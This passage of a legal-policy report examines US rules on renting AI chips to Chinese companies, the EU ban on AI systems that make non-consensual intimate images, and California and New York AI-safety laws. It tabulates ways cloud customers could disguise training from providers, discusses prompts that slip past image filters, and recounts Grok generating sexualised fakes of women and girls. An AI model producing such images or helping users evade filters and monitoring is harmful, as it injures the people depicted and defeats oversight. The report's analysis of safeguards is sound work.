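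The risk of losing lawful customers is greater outside China. After the United States introduced new licence requirements for Southeast Asia in November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media. The halt delays honest data centres as well as dishonest ones, and some may look at Chinese suppliers. Reliable location checks could reduce these delays and losses if they let Nvidia resume sales to buyers whose chips are confirmed to be in the right place, rather than stop deliveries to whole countries.

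## What must a cloud provider know about who rents its computers?

A company that US law bars from buying AI chips can still try to rent them. For years a Chinese developer could train its models on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing an export licence for the service, because the chips never went to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers and foreign data centres to get a licence before they provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. BIS expects them to identify these customers.

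### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The customer uploads its own program and data and downloads its own results, while the machine stays where it is.

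The gap mattered little while most rented machines ran on processors that anyone could buy. It became serious in October 2022, when BIS began restricting exports of AI chips to China but Chinese companies could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips. But those imports also served American cloud companies and local customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China, so import figures are a poor measure of how much Chinese companies rented.

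Press reports give some idea of the scale. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train a model on about 300 rented servers. It later reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion on AI computing outside China in 2025. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and building, that sum would pay for about 170,000 chips. This is only a rough estimate of one company's plans. A total for China is harder to estimate because neither the providers nor their tenants publish figures.

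### Earlier attempts to close the gap

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in October 2023 that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover developers of the most advanced models without affecting most customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that renting out computing power is in some ways easier to control than selling chips, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets.

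In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners. Providers would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have generally banned renting to Chinese companies, and it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

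The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. The identity checks rested on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, mainly to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. (A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required similar checks by operators of large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.)

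Congress has tried a more direct route with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items as well as over their export. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill has not become law and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that officials once thought they needed the extra power.

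### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule without the new law. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They tried to stay within the existing statute by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed (D:5) country such as China. Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability that it does or will.

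The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre in Japan buys servers for Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the servers haven't moved. The data centre then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of this. A court might well ask why Congress was considering a bill on remote access if the export statute already covered it.

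The table applies the rule to invented cases. In each one, the supplier or operator knows the facts, and the older control discussed below applies only where noted.

| Arrangement | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An Irish data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Dublin subsidiary | Yes |
| It rents the subsidiary 500 H100s out of 20,000 | No, because 500 is below the threshold |
| It rents the subsidiary 500 H100s out of 900 | Yes, under the older control, because the subsidiary uses more than half |
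| Two linked sites each rent it 400 H100s | Yes, because the rule adds them together |
| A Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No |

The last case is a large exception. The National Law Review points out that the text does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company therefore does not need an export licence under this rule to rent chips in a Virginia data centre, although US authorities can demand records from that data centre much more easily than from one in Johor.

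The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This separation could be a real safeguard, or a way to keep each site below the threshold.

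The rule is less clear about how to count several customers at one site. It refers to computing provided to "companies" in the plural, so ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each may together exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking computing power for each customer group. A cautious operator would also track the total for all its Chinese-owned customers.

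**Indirect access.** A provider may need to look beyond its own customer, because the rule applies if a customer from another country is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training or supplying models to one. Read literally, the rule could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 chips, mostly serves Europeans and sells one model to a firm in Shanghai. BIS will probably have to clarify how closely the rented computing must be connected to the Chinese buyer.

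A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that changing to a restricted use later would require one, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This notice makes it hard for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rule. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so some large rentals to Chinese companies may continue.

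**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that BIS does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is the natural reading.

BIS reads the 2023 headquarters test as having always covered a remote user with more than 50% of a data centre's computing. An operator whose Chinese tenant uses 60% of its chips could therefore give BIS evidence of a past violation by applying for a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past services contestable. The claims can be consistent with the 2009 advice that renting was outside the rules, because BIS can maintain that renting was lawful but shipping the chips for that purpose was not. But a company could hardly have been expected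 to work that out from the advice.

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed if a Chinese company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The supplier must report the company, the amount of computing and its own checks. The exemption does not cover a system that generates text, images or software, or that contains a model that does. A cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would not qualify. Katten warns that the explanation published with the rule seems to require operators serving recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days, so an operator should confirm that the exemption applies before relying on it.

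### When the data centre will not answer

Legal commentaries differ on what missing customer information means for a supplier. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman call it a red flag that the supplier must resolve, while WilmerHale and Holland & Knight write that the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Note 3 of the rule, as quoted by the National Law Review, supports both readings. It makes a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the supplier resolves it before proceeding.

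With an ordinary red flag, BIS would have to show that the supplier's failure to follow up amounted to knowledge. Under Note 3, BIS can rely on the missing answer unless the supplier shows that it resolved the problem. Suppose a server maker asks a Thai data centre who its customers are, and the centre replies that this is confidential. The server maker cannot ship and argue later that it had no evidence of Chinese customers. It could ask an independent auditor to check the customer list, or refuse the sale.

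Even when nothing looks suspicious, BIS expects the supplier to get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any customer is under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to that information.

This is still a duty of care, though a demanding one, because a supplier that properly checks convincing answers but is deceived by a forger lacks the knowledge needed to break the rule.

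### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. So do 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s, by the National Law Review's count. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice the threshold in a year without a licence. The Malaysian cluster of 300 servers would have had about three times the threshold if each server held eight H100s.

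To see what a customer could do at the threshold, suppose it rents 760 H100s for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days:

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token. The customer could therefore train a model with 30 billion active parameters on about 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,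 which would take roughly four months on these chips.

The same amount of computing can train a better model in 2026 than in earlier years because training methods have improved. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would achieve what took about eight times as many, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, two years earlier. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, and progress has probably been faster recently. A tenant at the threshold could therefore train a model clearly better than the original GPT-4 in three months. It could not match the leading American developers, whose clusters are more than a hundred times larger.

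Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its work, could nearly double the number of operations. The chip performs about twice as many operations per second, but its TPP stays the same because each number has half as many bits.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a month exceeds it, although the first gets about 21 times as much computing. A limit on total operations would more closely match the danger from training, but providers would have to add up a customer's use over months to apply it. Anyone can check a limit on chips on the day the contract starts.

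A limit of 758 chips is generous for running a finished model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so even at 10% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could generate about a million tokens a second from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. That is enough for a large intelligence agency to sift through huge numbers of documents. A group using a downloaded model to write malicious code would need only a tiny fraction of that capacity, so the rule would not affect the group.

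### What the provider can see

Identity checks show who is renting the chips, but much of the rule depends on what the customer does with them. A provider has several sources of information about this, none of which requires reading the customer's data.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The account holder and who pays | Use a shell company or a reseller |
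| Number of chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Spread the work over several providers |
| Power use | Steady heavy use for weeks suggests training | Add pauses or pointless calculations |
| Traffic between chips | Regular bursts suggest that chips are training one model together | Add dummy traffic or change the timing |
| Traffic to the internet | Many small requests suggest a model serving users | Send requests through another server |

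The number of chip-hours is the hardest of these to falsify. It sets an upper limit on how many operations the customer ran, but it doesn't show whether they were for a weather forecast or a weapons simulation.

Classifiers like the one with 95% accuracy can sort workloads by their physical traces, but much of the data behind this research comes from users who had no reason to disguise their jobs. For example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a labelled dataset for classifying workloads in 2022, drawn from a university cluster. A smuggler's customer has a reason to disguise training, and readings from the chip itself were also less clear when training was disguised.

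Disguising a training run need not cost much. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 760 chips for 90 days costs about $4.1 million. If pauses and dummy traffic made the training take 25% longer, the customer would pay about $1 million more. That might deter a start-up but would not stop a military laboratory.

The rule exempts recommender systems, but this evidence may not distinguish them from language models. Older recommenders look up entries in huge tables, which puts a different load on the chips than training a language model does. But in 2024 researchers at Meta described recommenders built much like language models. A provider that sees steady training on 1,000 chips may be unable to tell which kind of model its customer is building. If so, it will have to rely on the customer's word or ask to inspect the software.

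Encryption limits inspection further. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data encrypted or walled off while the chip works on it, so that even the cloud provider that owns the machine cannot read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider can still count the chips and measure their power use.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for an inspector to check that a declared training run took place without watching all of it. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training, and the developer would later show the inspector how its training program and data produced those weights. This would require new software on the chips and a developer willing to take part, so it would work better as a licence condition than as a way to find a customer who is hiding.

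### What bank checks have achieved

Egan and Heim took their model from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules have a discouraging record. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that governments recover about $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%. He put the cost of compliance at about $300 billion. A 2011 United Nations report estimated that authorities seize about 0.2% of criminal proceeds worldwide. Europol found that about 1.1% was confiscated in the European Union.

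These figures show that governments recover very little criminal money, but they are weak evidence about how much crime the checks prevent. If customer checks deterred 30% of money laundering, and the police recovered 0.1% of the rest, Pol's measure would still be 0.1%. The total amount of criminal money is also little more than an educated guess. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data were too poor to evaluate the system properly. The poor data also leave supporters of the checks without good evidence that they work.

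Narrower studies are more informative. Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams found that after Colombia tightened its anti-money-laundering rules, bank deposits fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking. The rules seem to have kept some criminal money out of banks, but the affected banks then cut lending elsewhere, which hurt honest borrowers.

Reporting has worked less well. American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. Some of the rest may have helped investigators without the bank knowing. But a bank that can be fined for failing to report, and faces no penalty for reporting too much, will file many useless reports. Cloud providers would have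 the same incentive if the law punished only missing reports.

Misuse is easier to screen for in cloud computing than in banking. Criminals can split money into thousands of small payments and recombine it later, and no bank could afford to investigate all its customers closely. Training a large model needs many chips working closely together, usually in one place, and few customers rent that many. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 200 of whom rent more than 750 chips. Investigating all 200 at $20,000 each would cost $4 million. At the price assumed above, a customer renting 760 H100s for a year would pay over $16 million, so the check would add about 0.1% to the bill.

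The comparison is less favourable for misuse that needs only a few chips. A provider looking for someone who writes malicious code on eight chips faces much the same problem as a bank looking for a drug dealer's $5,000 deposit.

### Shell companies and resellers

The same banking research shows how easily identity checks can fail. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that provide this service. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the international standard more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

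A Chinese laboratory could therefore set up a Delaware company with a hired director and rent chips abroad in the company's name. Under the November rule, the company's ultimate parent would still be Chinese, but someone would have to discover that. The US Treasury made this harder in March 2025, when it exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government.

BIS partly anticipated the problem by asking for checks on control as well as ownership. A company may have no Chinese shareholder and still be controlled by a Chinese customer that pays all its bills. A provider has a reasonable chance of noticing when a company with three employees and no product rents $16 million of computing a year. In that case, the provider would probably learn more by asking where the money comes from than by asking for more incorporation documents.

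Resellers come between the provider and the user. A data centre's owner may lease its chips to a cloud company, which sells time through an online marketplace. The owner then sees one large, respectable customer rather than the marketplace's hundreds of small ones. Katten advises data centres to use contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers and suspend their service.

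### Privacy and foreign competitors

Closer checks expose customers' secrets to more people. Under the November rule, a data centre should share information about its customer checks with the company that sells it chips. A developer may not want Nvidia or a server maker to know how much computing it rents, particularly if that company also supplies its rivals. An independent auditor could confirm to the seller that the data centre had checked its customers, without revealing the full customer list, though BIS would need to make clear that this is enough.

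European data protection law adds a difficulty when the records name individual owners. It lets a company process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, but only one imposed by the EU or a member state. A German data centre that passes owners' names to an American supplier would need another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the owners' privacy. It probably has one for a customer renting 1,000 chips, since the check concerns a few shareholders and a serious risk. The same check would be much harder to justify for every student who rents one chip for an afternoon, so the threshold protects privacy as well as saving money.

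A common objection to checks by cloud providers is that customers can avoid American providers' intrusive questions by going to foreign providers that don't ask them. This was a serious weakness of the 2024 proposal, which covered American providers and their resellers. The November rule avoids much of this problem by attaching the duty to the chips. A Malaysian provider that rents out Nvidia chips has the same duty as an Amazon data centre in Malaysia, so it gains no lawful advantage by asking fewer questions. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing of chips.

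But the rule does not cover a cloud provider that uses Chinese chips made without American technology, and BIS has little direct power over a foreign company that already has the chips it needs. BIS can put the company on the Entity List, which cuts off further supplies and support. That could end the business of a provider that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. A provider that plans to run its current chips for a few more years and then close might decide that one large Chinese customer is worth the risk.

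## What must the maker of a model do to stop others misusing it?

A company that runs its own model can prevent misuse more easily than a chip seller or a cloud provider, because it trains the model, receives every request and can refuse to answer. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that built its system for another purpose breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate. American states have mostly asked for less. California and New York want the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

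### From Grok to a ban

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained new picture-editing features on the social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls, which users made and shared directly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That estimate included images of people in swimwear or underwear, so it doesn't show how many were nude.

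EU law already covered part of the problem. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must remove illegal content once they know about it, and the largest must assess the risks of new features. But Seck and Maier point out that this law helps only when someone shares the image on a platform. A directive on violence against women, which member states must apply from 2027, makes it a crime to produce such an image and then make it accessible to the public. Neither law bans the tool, and according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the ban, wanted to "tackle the technology behind it".

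In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to delay some of its duties. The proposal did not include the ban, which Spain later suggested to the other governments. Their reactions appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium and Ireland were in favour, Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws, and Finland opposed anything that might delay the bill, including new prohibitions. In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament each added their own version of the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) finds the final text more detailed than either. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

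### When does a provider break the ban?

The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It treats providers, which put AI systems on the market, differently from deployers, which use them other than for private purposes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

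- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider claims in its advertising and instructions, so a website that promises to undress anyone can't escape the ban by asking users in the small print to get consent. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about file-sharing companies that tried to attract people who wanted to copy music illegally. A provider may still offer a system for lawful adult images, but the regulation's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

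"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective test based on what a sensible provider would expect, so a provider can break the ban without knowing that anyone has misused its system. By contrast, US export law generally holds a seller liable for what a buyer does only if the seller was at least aware of a high probability that it would happen. After the Grok episode, no company that lets people upload photographs for editing could credibly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable.

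"Reproducible" seems to exclude freak results, but the regulation doesn't set how often a request must succeed. A request that produces a forbidden image half the time is plainly reproducible. If it works only once in 1,000 attempts on average, a user who tries 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a patient stalker might try that many times. A regulator could reasonably decide this second case either way.

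The condition about technical modification limits which workarounds a provider must anticipate. Rewording a request does not modify the model, so the provider must prepare for common attempts to get around its safeguards that way. Retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs, however, is probably a significant modification.

The most important words are "reasonable and adequate". Suitable measures listed in the recitals include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which implies that some failures are acceptable. As in the American tugboat case, a provider can't excuse a weak filter by pointing out that its rivals' filters are no better.

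The phrase "reliably prevent" comes closest to a guarantee. In the article, it describes the aim of safeguards that need only be reasonable and adequate, although read alone it might mean that a single forbidden image is a breach. Recitals guide courts but can't override the articles, so the EU's Court of Justice could still require more reliability than the recitals suggest.

Finally, a provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. This duty continues after launch. Under the recitals, a provider that keeps control of its system, for example by offering it through a website, should do more than one that has published its weights.

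The second part of the ban is therefore a duty of care. A provider can breach it by having no safeguards, even if no one has made a forbidden image yet, but is not in breach when a determined user defeats good safeguards. Under a guarantee, the provider would be in breach only once someone made a forbidden image, however good its safeguards were.

The ban on intimate images is also narrower than the outrage behind it might suggest. It covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's exposed intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity, so it excludes cartoons and partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts hidden. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions Grok's fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The ban would not cover an ordinary bikini picture, even a humiliating one.

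A tester who defeats a model's safeguards against child abuse material may produce illegal images. The ban exempts legitimate testing only where national law recognises a defence for it. A test may therefore be lawful in one member state but not in another.

### Three image services

The first of three invented services is a "nudifier", where users upload a photograph of a clothed woman and receive a realistic nude. Producing these images is the system's intended purpose, so nobody needs to examine its safeguards unless it reliably obtains the woman's consent. A filter that blocks photographs of celebrities would not be enough, because it would leave other women unprotected.

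The second service is a general image editor. Each month it receives 50,000 requests for forbidden images and its filters block 99.9% of them, so 50 get through. Under a guarantee, the provider would be responsible for all 50. Under the ban, it has probably done enough if its filters match the best available, it has tested them against known ways of evading them, and it acts on complaints.

Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets past the filter nine times out of ten. The provider still has a good defence if the trick was new and it blocks the trick within days, but the filter is no longer adequate if victims report the trick and the provider leaves it working for two months. Speed matters because 1,000 uses a day would produce about 900 images daily, compared with 50 a month before.

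The third service is a general image editor without filters. Its terms of use prohibit sexual images of real people, but the model produces them on request. The provider breaks the ban because the output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the terms don't stop users who ignore them. The conclusion could change if the developer had removed all nudity from the training data and the model couldn't draw realistic intimate parts. Cleaning the data might then be an adequate safeguard, or the forbidden output might not be reproducible.

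### Who enforces the ban

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and Cuatrecasas notes that the 2026 amendments extend this concession to somewhat larger firms.

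The concession makes the fine weakest against the businesses that the ban most obviously targets. A nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €140,000. If it makes €1 million a year in profit, it could pay that fine and keep 86% of the profit. Authorities therefore have to rely on other powers, such as ordering the system off the market, and on criminal prosecution where national law allows it.

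National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, are the main enforcers, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok meets both conditions, so the AI Office would handle it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

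Several authorities were not ready. UA.News, relaying a report by Politico, writes that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators when the ban took effect, and that eleven other countries had made temporary appointments. Nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites in the EU were still accessible that day. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known of the deadline since July.

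### What the EU expects of general-purpose models

The AI Act has prohibited other uses of AI since February 2025, including harmful manipulation and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment). A general-purpose chatbot could help with several of these uses. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 on these prohibitions. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

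The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, as far as feasible and proportionate. Providers should exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use and tell business customers how to use the system properly. They should keep checking that the safeguards work and update them when necessary. The terms of use won't stop a determined user, but they give the provider clear grounds for closing an account once monitoring reveals misuse.

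The 2026 ban makes much of this advice legally binding for one kind of output. The Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban took effect, and will accept comments on them until 8 January 2027.

The AI Act sets further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The customer with 760 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 13 months to reach that figure. Providers of these models must:

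- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Its signatories assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. They must also decide who within the company is responsible for each part of the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing independent assurance. This division could matter after an incident, because a regulator would have good reason to doubt the company's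 care if the sales director alone had decided that the model was safe to release.

These are duties of care too, because the law requires providers to reduce risks, not to eliminate them. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some duties are lighter for open-source models, but those on systemic risk are not.

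The systemic-risk rules would do little about nudifiers, because image models can be much smaller than the models those rules cover. Training Stable Diffusion, a well-known image model from 2022, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, training took about 7 × 10²² operations, or about 1/150 of the threshold. Sexual fakes call for a rule based on a model's output, because a rule based on size is suited to misuse that requires great capability, such as designing a weapon.

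### California and New York

American state laws on advanced models concentrate on catastrophes.

| Law | Main duty concerning misuse | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training; 30% for later violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
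| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reporting | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, commission yearly audits and be able to shut down the models they controlled.

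An early version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In August 2024 legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". Suppose a developer spends six months testing a model and misses an obscure way of using it to design a pathogen. Under the reasonable care standard, a court would compare the testing with what a careful developer would have done. Under the earlier wording, the court might have asked whether the developer was justified in vouching for the model at all, and the answer would depend more on whether harm occurred.

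The change was probably smaller than it sounded, since neither version required developers to eliminate all risk, and auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence. Still, American courts have applied the reasonable care standard for more than a century, so developers could better predict how judges would rule.

The bill would also have required companies operating very large computing clusters to check their customers. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

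A cluster counted only if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or roughly half as many at 8-bit. The federal rule of November 2026 on renting to Chinese companies applies above 758 H100s, so it covers far smaller customers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on the cost and size of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. His point about size is fair, as nudifiers show, but it is a better reason to add rules for smaller models than to have none for the largest.

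SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves out the general duty of care. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

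Under SB 53, a developer is liable for breaking its own published promises, hiding an incident or making false statements about risk. It is not liable merely because a customer misuses its model, even if its precautions were inadequate, as long as it described them honestly and followed them. This rule is easy to enforce, but it encourages developers to promise less. A developer that promises to test each model for 100 hours and stops at 90 breaks the law, while one that promises only ten hours and completes them does not.

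In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

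### Paying the victims

Most of these laws provide for penalties that are paid to the state rather than to victims. A victim in the EU may have a separate claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985.

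The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect given its foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. Suppose a contractor accidentally switches off an image service's filter, even though the provider chose and supervised the contractor well. The provider might avoid a fine if it corrected the lapse immediately, but it could still owe compensation for the harm done in the meantime.

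This liability is stricter than a duty of care but falls short of a guarantee. The product was not defective if its filter was as safe as the public could expect, even if a skilled user defeated it. If the product was defective, the user's wrongdoing does not reduce the provider's liability to the victim. The provider may still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

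Under the directive, a woman whose colleague made a sexual fake of her would have to prove physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of private data. Diagnosed depression would qualify, but humiliation or loss of privacy alone would not. She would also have to prove that the defect caused her illness. Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the provider refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the 2026 ban may well count, though no court has decided this yet.

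### What states allege against OpenAI

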